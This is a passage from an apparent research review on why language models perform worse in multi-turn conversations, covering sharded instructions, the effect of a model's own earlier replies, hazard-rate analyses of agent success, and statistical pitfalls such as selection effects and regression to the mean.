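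The recap condition is better evidence that the conversation history hurts performance. Its last message contains the same list of facts as the concatenated condition, so the model doesn't have to find them in earlier turns, but GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the list alone. The model's own earlier attempts are the most likely reason for the difference, and experiments that edit those replies can test this more directly. The recap also indicated that the model's previous answers were wrong and gave it another try, so the improvement over the sharded condition may not come entirely from repeating the facts.

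### Extra chances to be right

The scoring favours the sharded condition, so it doesn't explain the drop. A model that gets the instruction in five messages can make up to five attempts and is scored on the best one, while a model that gets it in one message has only one attempt. The conversation stops at the first correct answer, so the model can't spoil it later. As Laban and colleagues point out, a model could also guess correctly before it had all the facts, for example by remembering the test question from training. The true loss is therefore probably larger than 39%.

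The same rule makes the shape of the curve less certain, because more pieces mean more attempts. Suppose a model's final answer is right 60% of the time with two pieces and 50% with eight, and each earlier attempt has a 5% chance of being right by luck. If the best attempt counts, the model scores 62% with two pieces and 65% with eight, so its score rises even though its final answers get worse. The rule can't have caused the drop at the second piece, but it might have caused some of the flatness afterwards.

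Errors in the simulation seem too rare to explain a drop of this size. In a manual check of 200 conversations, mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the tested model in about 2% of cases.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated user never objects to a wrong answer. If a model answers "three hours", the next message may mention the melting snowballs, but it doesn't say that the answer is wrong. Real users would often complain, which could help the model recover. They also misunderstand answers, leave things out and give up, so Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in real conversations. The experiment can't show whether the help from complaints would outweigh the harm from these other behaviors.

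### What the 39% measures

The 39% is the average drop in performance when a model gets an instruction in pieces and replies before it has them all. The drop is a real effect of the interaction, because the task and the standard for a good answer stay the same. Anyone who explains what they want bit by bit could see it.

This result is little evidence of what happens at turn 50, because the main experiment didn't compare short and long conversations in which every request was complete. The amount of text can't explain much of the drop, since unrelated chat of similar length reduced GPT-4o's performance far less in the experiment by Hankache and colleagues. Starting a fresh conversation helps when the user puts all the requirements into the first message, as Laban and colleagues recommend. A fresh start alone doesn't help, since every sharded conversation began that way.

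The misreading appears even in news coverage. The full headline of The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* attributes the loss to chatting "too long", although the article correctly describes tasks split across messages. It reports that Laban's team retested the same six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. These newer models lost 33% on average, a small improvement from 39%, and some lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

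### Misread intentions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offered a different explanation of the drop. They think an early guess is a reasonable response to an incomplete request, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive replies. The trouble is that the model guesses what a typical user would want. When the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model may take this as approval of its guess. They express the argument as

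P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where C is the conversation so far, R is a reply and I is something the user might want. The sum runs over all the possible intentions. If a model solves the right problem 95% of the time but works out which problem that is only 60% of the time, it will succeed about 57% of the time, leaving aside lucky answers.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The answering model receives only this request. The mediator follows a few general rules that another model drew from examples of failed conversations and the full instructions that worked. They tested it on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

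| | Full | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2's full score, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss. A memory tool that stored facts from the conversation helped GPT-4o-mini much less, raising its score from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgotten facts were probably not the main problem. Liu and colleagues also gave the pieces in a logical order, to check whether a confusing order had caused the original result. GPT-4o-mini still scored only 53.6, compared with 50.4 in the original experiment.

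Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that bigger or better-trained models can't close the gap because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That is true at the first turn, but by the last turn the user has revealed every piece. The mediator is also a language model reading the same conversation, and it usually reconstructs the request. They also describe the original loss as constant across models at about 60%, but 60% is roughly the share of performance that models kept.

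The mediator's success also doesn't prove that misread intentions caused the drop. One of the mediator's rules was to take details only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. The answering model therefore got a clearer request and also no longer saw its own wrong attempts. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving the model the rewritten request with the old conversation still attached. The recap condition comes close to this, and GPT-4o-mini's score of 66.5 there suggests that removing the history helps too, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

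### Rewording can cost more than splitting

Rewording did little damage in the original experiment, but it can matter more in other tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions into pieces, choosing questions whose answers require linking several facts. They tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations. Some conversations used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents at each turn and adds what it finds to the context. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one.

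Comparing the full question with the concatenated pieces shows how much rewording lowers performance, and comparing the concatenated pieces with the sharded version shows how much splitting lowers it further.

| | Full score | Lost to rewording | Lost to splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 |
| Search through a network of linked concepts (HippoRAG) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

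Without retrieval, more than half of the four-point loss came from rewording. With keyword search, splitting the question improved the score by 5.2 points. The reworded list was a poor search query, but each new message started another search, giving the software another chance to find the right documents. The scoring again counted the best attempt, so extra answers may have helped too. Across all seven search methods, the average loss was 11.7%, and rewording accounts for all of it, because splitting helped slightly on balance.

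Scores still dropped when the search found the right documents. In the quarter of paired conversations where it found every necessary passage with both versions of the question, the average score was 73.7 with the full version and 62.1 with the sharded one. Some of that difference may come from the wording.

The pattern of lower reliability and nearly intact ability didn't always hold either. With retrieval, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Without retrieval, unreliability stayed the same but aptitude fell by 4.0 points, so the models' best and worst runs both got worse.

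These losses are much smaller than 39%. This fits the original paper's suggestion that the drop should be largest when a new detail changes the whole solution, as it can in a computer program, whereas a short factual answer is easier to replace. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the task, and there is no reason to expect 39% in every conversation where information arrives gradually.

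### When the user changes the task

Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They took questions with known answers and built conversations backwards from them, in which the user might reveal a detail late, correct an earlier one, or switch from a related task. Every conversation ended with the original question, and only the last answer counted, so a model got no credit for extra attempts.

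The scores for GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the experiment's main comparison, were:

| | Maths | Database queries | Web-style search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details corrected | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two changes of task | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
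| Two of each, six changes in all | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

The middle three rows describe three-turn conversations that end with the same questions. In maths, changing the task lowered the score by 11.5 points, while revealing details late lowered it by only three. Since the number of turns was the same, their content must matter. On database queries, GPT-5.5 even did better after six changes than after two changes of task, though with only 100 questions this may be chance.

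GPT-5.5 lost little on maths problems when details arrived late, which is surprising because GPT-4o dropped from 93.8 to 67.9 on problems from the same collection in the 2025 experiment. GPT-5.5 is a stronger model and received only two late details. The simulated user also introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have signalled that the earlier answer was out of date.

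Some of the worst results probably come from a limit in the test. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software repair because it used up its 100 tool calls per turn. Tack and colleagues had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to reach it, and those models scored 72% and 76%. We therefore don't know how well GPT-5.1 would have done with more calls.

Tack and colleagues also varied the number of changes in maths conversations, and accuracy fell gradually as they added more changes of any kind. This is a reason to doubt that accuracy always stops falling after the second turn, especially since the scoring in the 2025 experiment could have hidden a later decline. But more changes also leave more outdated details and answers in the conversation, so the gradual fall doesn't show that length itself lowers accuracy.

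They also asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two late details but only 82% after two changes of task, so misreading the user's intentions seems to explain some of the errors. In another test, on database queries, each message restated everything the user currently wanted. This raised GPT-5.5's score after two changes of task from 65% to 75%, below the 80% it reached with a single complete question.

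## The effect of a model's own earlier answers

A wrong early answer, such as three hours for Jay's snowballs, stays in the context and can harm later replies. The model may build on that answer instead of starting again, and it may also copy the pattern of its earlier answers. Developers often put a few sample answers in a prompt because models are good at continuing a pattern, and a model's own replies look much like those samples. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents imitate their previous replies, and that a longer history makes the imitation stronger when the situation is identical.

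### One word is enough

The effect can appear after a single word. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong filled in the model's first answer, with "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in the other, and measured the difference in the second answer:

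coupling = ℓ(first answer "Yes") − ℓ(first answer "No")

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the odds that the model answers "Yes" to the second question. A coupling of 1 could mean that the chance of "Yes" is 62% in one conversation and 38% in the other. The two conversations differ by only one token, so that token must explain the difference. In every model, the first answer left a similar trace in the internal state regardless of topic, and removing that trace eliminated at least 83% of the coupling.

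This shows that a model's answer can change its next one, but not that the change is bad. Someone who has just called chess a sport has some reason to call it physically demanding, and a model that ignored its earlier answers would keep contradicting itself.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's errors lead to more errors, using a task in which every step is easy. Each model got a list of 100 words paired with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. Yet even the best model in the main group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

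A small, constant error rate could produce that result, but the models were also getting worse at the individual steps. The researchers scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score fell over the conversation.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, then tested the models at turn 100. The number of turns and the format stayed the same. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the next answer was.

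When the history contained no errors, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length also caused some of their decline. Three very large models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but got worse as the researchers added errors. Greater size had largely removed the effect of length but not that of earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model shown many wrong totals continues the conversation as an error-prone assistant would.

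Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also improved accuracy. This works for a running total, where only the last total matters, but it would remove an important instruction given at turn 2 of a long conversation. It also shortens the text, so the improvement is weaker evidence about the cause than the results from the rewritten histories.

Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the records of failed agent runs. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved an agent repeating or building on its mistakes. These are rough judgements, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't do the task, rather than because the earlier mistake influenced it. To find out, someone would have to rerun the task with the first mistake removed.

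### Copying a planted answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as if the model had given them earlier. Accuracy fell by 37% on problems about shapes, and by 36% on programming problems after five wrong replies. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy about as much on the shape problems (39%) and more on the programming problems (45%), so errors don't have to come from the model to lower its accuracy.

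On controversial claims, however, the model's supposed earlier words had more influence than the user's. The three models switched away from their usual position in 28% of replies when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user supported it. Without either, they switched in less than 5% of replies.

In tests of three small models, one planted wrong reply lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The number of turns rose with the number of mistakes, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But length alone wouldn't explain which wrong answers the models chose. On four-option science questions, after ten planted errors, between 75% and 99% of a model's wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with the third expected if it chose at random among the three wrong options.

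This was an unusual conversation, in which the user kept asking the same question and never objected to the answer. A model might reasonably take the repetition as a request to repeat its answer. Planted errors also differ from natural ones, which tend to occur on problems the model finds hard. Nam and colleagues found that training small models on histories with planted errors made them much better at ignoring such errors, but didn't reliably help them correct their own mistakes over several live attempts.

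### Reasoning helps some models more than others

In the running-total experiment, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software removed their old reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking "fixes" the effect.

That conclusion is too broad. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving it themselves. Here are some results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

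| | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |

(The researchers used ten problems of intermediate difficulty, with 16 attempts at each.)

Most open models did substantially worse even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. On a number puzzle, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were.

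Qwen3 models therefore resisted errors in one experiment but not in the other, most likely because they could ignore their earlier totals, while Cheng and colleagues explicitly asked them to examine the wrong solutions. Those solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task, which for the problems in the table included Qwen3-32B itself. Cheng and colleagues put the solutions in a single prompt instead of presenting them as the model's earlier replies, so the experiment tests the effect of reading mistakes in general, not specifically in conversations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were only slightly affected, which is a reason to expect smaller effects in today's strongest models.

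### Replacing all the earlier replies

Experiments with planted errors show that a bad history can do harm, but they don't measure how much harm a model's ordinary replies cause. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) edited histories that models had produced themselves. It first tested models on tasks revealed in pieces over several turns, scoring only the last answer so that extra attempts gave no advantage. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were lower than when models received the complete instruction at once, by .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B.

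The researchers then took each finished conversation, replaced all of the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577. That gain of .027 (95% interval .013 to .041) is only about a seventh of the average loss.

The small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by .223 on tasks that required calling software tools and fell by .133 on programming. They rose for four of the five models but fell by .149 for DeepSeek V3.2. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed in any rerun, but on 40 selected Qwen3-14B conversations, the model also did much better with edited histories than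 in unedited reruns.

Removing earlier replies may have hurt performance on programming tasks because those replies often contain most of a working program. Without them, the model has to write the whole program at the last turn from requirements scattered over the conversation. A wrong tool call probably contains less that the model can reuse.

Earlier replies may cause more than a seventh of the loss. The edit removed good work along with bad, so .027 is the net effect of removing both. Correcting the mistakes and keeping everything else might recover far more. It is also unusual for an assistant to say "Acknowledged" five times in a row, and that may itself have hurt performance.

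### Was the shorter text responsible?

Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the context. To check whether the shorter context explained the gain, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 trajectories, the short replacements raised scores by .069 and the length-matched ones by .068, which suggests that the gain came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the context.

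The lengths match only approximately because the researchers counted words separated by spaces, not tokens. A line of code without spaces counts as one word but may contain dozens of tokens. When they checked the Qwen3-14B histories, the token counts differed substantially. The interval around the difference between the two conditions also runs from about −.04 to .04, so length could still account for much of a .069 gain. The conversations were also short, so the result is weak evidence about an exchange of 100,000 tokens.

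### Replacing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also tried to find out which replies lowered performance. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when given the complete instruction. In each, they replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and let the model write its later replies again. They repeated this for every earlier reply in the conversation.

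At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of the conversations. Among conversations with a pass-or-fail task, 48.4% had a replacement that turned failure into success. With every conversation weighted equally, however, 57.6% of replacements left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. Replies near the end were no more likely to matter than earlier ones, so deleting the most recent replies would not be a good general remedy.

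The 63.7% doesn't apply to conversations in general, because the researchers chose failures in advance. It is also high partly because each conversation had about six chances to improve. If each replacement had a 10% chance of raising the score merely because the model rewrote its later replies, 47% of conversations would show at least one improvement. The average effect is more informative. On the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, a replacement raised the score by .085 compared with unedited reruns, a modest gain but unlikely to be chance.

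Replaying recorded user messages creates another problem, because a real user would react to a different reply. If an assistant answered a request for code with "Acknowledged", most people would ask where the code was. This matters less here than in an ordinary chat, because the simulated user mainly revealed the next piece of the task whatever the model had said. Still, the experiment measures only how replies affect the model directly, not any effect they have by changing what the user says next.

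### Real chats without the assistant's side

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied 350 real conversations of five to ten turns. They had four models answer the users' messages again with different parts of the history removed, and used GPT-5 to compare the answers. One-sentence summaries of the earlier replies usually worked about as well as the full text, and sometimes better. Removing all the earlier replies had mixed results. When the history contained each model's own replies, two smaller models did better without them, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B did better with them.

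Of the messages after the first turn, 36.4% were new requests that made sense without the conversation history. Others depended on it, such as one from a user who had asked for references and then wrote that "the second one is not working". No model could deal with that message without access to the earlier references.

Huang and colleagues also looked for what they call context pollution, in which something from an earlier reply wrongly carries over into a later one. In one case, a user received code for one way of plotting data and then asked for another, but the model kept a setting that suited only the first. A second model, acting as judge, found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%).

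The researchers then took 96 of these cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in all 96. This is limited evidence against an effect of length, because pollution by definition means carrying something over from an earlier reply, and a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. The result rules out length as the source of those errors, but the new answers might have had other faults.

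The maths results are easier to interpret because the problems have known answers. Removing the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy on 103 problems revealed in pieces.

### Histories without mistakes

If a model's earlier errors cause much of the decline, longer conversations without errors should do little harm. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this with 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns. Every model received the same histories, which reviewers had checked for mistakes by the assistant, and answered only the final message. Average scores stayed about level as the number of turns increased.

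A model that imitates its earlier answers can repeat good behaviour as well as errors, and on some tasks a correct history seemed to help. Models followed standing instructions as well or better in conversations with more recorded speech. Gosai and colleagues think this is because the earlier replies had already followed the instructions and served as examples.

The flat curve has a serious weakness, however, because the people who recorded the conversations stopped each one when a model failed. A three-turn conversation therefore ends with a message that made a model fail early, while an eight-turn one ends with a message that did so only after several attempts. This selection could even out differences in difficulty or hide a decline. The experiment also has no matching histories containing errors, so the rewritten totals are much better evidence that mistakes matter.

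Some declines occurred even with a clean history. One group of tasks tested whether a model would stand by its earlier correct statements when a user questioned them. The average success rate was 33.3% when the user had spoken for less than a minute in total, and 20.0% at three to five minutes. Longer recordings may have contained harder challenges, but the amount of speech could also have an effect separate from the number of turns.

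### A real effect, but of what?

When Li and colleagues changed only the model's earlier replies and kept the user's messages fixed, the quality of the final answer changed, so this is a real effect of the interaction. But it doesn't require a long conversation. One wrong reply can make the next answer worse at turn 2, and a wrong solution pasted into a first message can have a similar effect. A large model whose 99 earlier replies were all correct is still almost perfect at turn 100.

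Length still matters indirectly, because a longer conversation has more chances to pick up an error. Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 2% of turns while its history is clean, and on 10% of turns once the history contains any mistake, and that it never recovers:

| Turn | Chance that the history contains a mistake | Chance of a mistake at this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 17% | 3.3% |
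| 50 | 63% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 86% | 8.9% |

The error rate more than quadruples, although length has no direct effect in this example. A user would be right to expect worse answers at turn 100 and to start a new conversation after a mistake. But restarting every 20 turns would discard many histories that contain no mistakes.

In this example, a researcher who stopped each run at its first mistake would wrongly conclude that the model never got worse. The chance of a mistake stays at 2% until the first one occurs, and all of the decline happens afterwards.

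## Falling curves that come from counting, selection and scoring

Stopping every run at its first mistake can hide a real decline. It is at least as easy to find a false one, because common ways of counting, selecting and scoring runs can produce a falling curve even when the model does equally well at every turn.

### Whole runs and single turns

The share of runs without a mistake falls steeply even when the hazard, the chance of a first failure at each turn, stays at 2%. If h(t) is the hazard at turn t, the share of runs without a failure after n turns is

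S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

S can never rise, even if the hazard falls at every turn, so a falling S doesn't show that a model is getting worse.

Scoring each turn separately, as Sinha and colleagues did on a task of keeping running totals, shows whether a model is getting worse or its errors are just accumulating. If a model is right 99% of the time at every turn, fewer than half of its runs will still be free of errors after 69 turns, but its accuracy per turn will stay at 99%.

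Counting could explain much of the decline in a storytelling experiment. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as narrators of interactive stories based on 100 film plots, while another model played a character who tried to break the plot. A run failed the first time the narrator contradicted an established fact, broke a rule of the plot or ignored the player, so the share of surviving runs could not rise with more turns. Runs without a failure could last up to 100 turns. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns in 42% of its runs, and the researchers describe survival as declining sharply as interactions get longer.

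A constant hazard of 4.2% would also leave 42% of runs after 20 turns. GPT-5.2's hazard seems to have fallen later, because its runs lasted 32.9 turns on average, while a constant 4.2% would give about 23. Failures bunched just before turn 20 couldn't explain the difference. A chart of the hazard at each turn would show directly whether the hazard fell. The chart should also give the number of runs still going, because the late estimates may depend on very few runs.

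### The half-life of an agent

The best-known argument for a constant hazard concerns agents that work alone. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gave them 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each task takes a human. Success rates fell as the tasks got longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule fits these results about as well as METR's own curve:

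chance of success = ½^(t / T)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The rule also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a half-life of 59 minutes, the predicted length is 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15.

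Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, an agent would do worse on long tasks even if its performance didn't decline as it worked.

Hamilton (2026) tested the rule against a more flexible one, the Weibull curve:

chance of success = exp[−(t / λ)ᵏ]

If k is 1, the hazard is constant; if k is below 1, it falls during a task; and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). With a k of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of the models, an agent would have a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

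Taken literally, this means that agents become more reliable as they work, the opposite of degradation. But Hamilton points out that the longer tasks in these data are also harder. The Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's. Each task has only one length, so the data compare short tasks with long ones, not the first hour of a run with its fifth.

### When fragile runs fail first

The average hazard can fall even if no run becomes safer. Suppose half of all runs are fragile, with a constant 10% chance of failing at each turn, and the other half are robust, with a constant 1% chance.

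| Turn | Runs still going | Fragile runs among them | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 48% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 31% | 1% | 1.1% |

The average hazard drops by four fifths because the fragile runs fail and leave the sample. The same process can hide real degradation, since the average could stay flat even if every run is getting worse.

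In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the marshmallow test, an experiment on children's patience, for eight models. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two. Agents gave in at the first step in 6.2% of the 84,540 runs. The published totals imply that, on average, only about 0.7% of the agents still waiting gave in at each later step.

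The hazard followed different patterns in different models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had an almost flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run. Pooling these models can make it look as if an agent that survives the first step has become steadier. The experiment also mixed personas, and with other conditions equal, agents told to play a child had 8.65 times the odds of giving in at any given step compared with those playing an adult. Researchers should therefore plot the hazard separately for each model and condition, though runs within one group can still differ in ways nobody recorded.

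Agents that gave in during the last six steps cited fatigue or boredom as the main reason in 19.7% of their explanations, compared with 10.6% overall. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely repeating how people talk about waiting, so these explanations are poor evidence that the models had degraded.

### Testing the half-life again

METR's tasks could be a mixture of the same kind, as Ord warned in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that if a Weibull curve with k below 1 fits the success rates, tasks that each have a constant hazard could have produced exactly that curve, and so could tasks whose hazards rise. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard but some were harder than others, and the fitted k was 0.53. Hamilton's estimates therefore can't show that hazards fall within a task.

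Running each task several times can help show whether hazards rise within tasks. If a task has a constant hazard r per minute, two separate runs of t minutes both succeed with probability (e^(−rt))² = e^(−2rt), which is also the chance that one run of 2t minutes succeeds. The two probabilities match for every r, so they also match when averaged over tasks with different hazards, provided long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. If hazards rise within tasks, one run of 2t minutes is less likely to succeed than two runs of t minutes are to both succeed.

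Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and only weak evidence of a rising one for some of the strongest models. When Zhao used pairs of runs from different batches, the hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's older dataset and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten strongest models in the newer dataset showed this result.

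The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next step. A 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a shorter one. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short problem, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem had 96 steps.

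For Qwen3-8B, most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, and a researcher who sees only the final results could easily mistake this for an agent getting worse as it works.

There was also a real late decline. In the first experiment, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 points lower than a constant hazard would produce. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. The new problem had shorter lists and also removed the model's earlier reasoning, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

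Zhao's remedy takes fairly little effort. Test developers can create long tasks that begin with the same steps as shorter ones, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

### Who is left at turn 20

Runs can also leave the sample because they succeed. Suppose an agent works on 60 easy tasks, where it gets 95% of steps right, and 40 hard ones, where it gets 60% right. At turn 5 all the tasks are in progress and the average is 81%. By turn 20 the easy ones are finished and the average is 60%, even though the agent's accuracy on the hard tasks hasn't changed.

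Researchers can detect this by taking only the runs that reached turn 20 and checking how they were doing at turn 5. If those runs were already at 60%, the decline came from the change in the sample. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) makes the broader point that the same agent behaviour can get different scores depending on which parts of a run an evaluation selects.

A harmful influence can also look helpful when only the surviving conversations are left to measure. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges, such as emotional appeals or claims of expertise. A sudden change from one message to the next raised the hazard of inconsistency, but a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. The researchers suggest that the models had adapted.

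That may be right, but a conversation can accumulate a lot of change only if the model keeps answering correctly. The models that remain after several large shifts may have been more confident in the answer from the start. Assigning the amount of change at random would separate the two explanations, as long as the analysis included every conversation from the first challenge onwards.

### More turns, more chances

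If a model has a 10% chance of giving way to any one challenge, at least one of five independent challenges will succeed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. Longer conversations will therefore look worse on a test that counts any failure and better on one that counts any success, such as a test that scores the best of several answers.

For a fair comparison, researchers need to give the model the same number of attempts in fresh conversations. If five separate first messages also succeed 41% of the time, the shared history has added nothing. Researchers have to run this comparison rather than rely on the formula, because the formula assumes independent attempts. If a challenge always works on 10% of questions and never on the rest, five attempts succeed no more often than one. Repeated runs do tend to agree, according to an analysis by Nguyen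 and Fithian that Zhao cites. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs.

The storytelling experiment shows how easily failure rates per run can mislead when runs differ in length. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player, and the share of runs that failed because the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 18%. They suggest that cooperative players give the narrator more to respond to. But these runs averaged 46 turns instead of 22, so the narrator had about twice as many chances to fail. Per 100 turns, such failures fell from 0.59 to 0.39.

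Dividing by the number of turns doesn't always remove the effect. A memory system called HiAgent lengthened GPT-4o-mini's runs from 22 turns to 30, and the share of runs with the same kind of failure rose from 13% to 38%. The rate more than doubled, to 1.26 failures per 100 turns, so the longer runs explain only part of the increase.

### Failures that improve when rerun

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. A researcher runs every task once, then retries the 30 or so failures with the model's earlier replies deleted. About 21 of them now succeed, which is as many as would have succeeded if the researcher had changed nothing, because the failures were bad luck. The result is therefore not evidence that the earlier replies were doing harm.

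When researchers select results because they are unusually bad, repeat results tend to be better, since bad luck contributed to the first ones. This is called regression to the mean. Researchers can control for it with an unedited replay. They rerun each conversation from the same point, once with the edit and once without, and count only the difference between the two new results as an effect of the edit.

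Li and colleagues needed this control when they replaced single replies with "Acknowledged", because they had selected conversations that had gone badly. Replacing one reply raised the score by .148 on average over the original, but some of that gain would probably have appeared in any rerun.

The smaller gain, .085 in the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, is the one measured against unedited replays (95% interval .027 to .154). The two averages come from different sets of conversations, so the difference between them doesn't measure regression to the mean. Of 219 edits, 57 led to a better result than the unedited replay, 127 made no difference and 35 led to a worse one. Counting only the 57 would have made the edits look much more useful than they were. Replacing all the earlier replies at once in the same conversations produced a larger gain of .358 over an unedited replay (.215 to .510), so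 regression to the mean can't explain that improvement.

Results can vary by chance even at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness. Li and colleagues picked the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice at that setting. In 17 of the 60, whether the edit helped, harmed or made no difference varied across the three runs.

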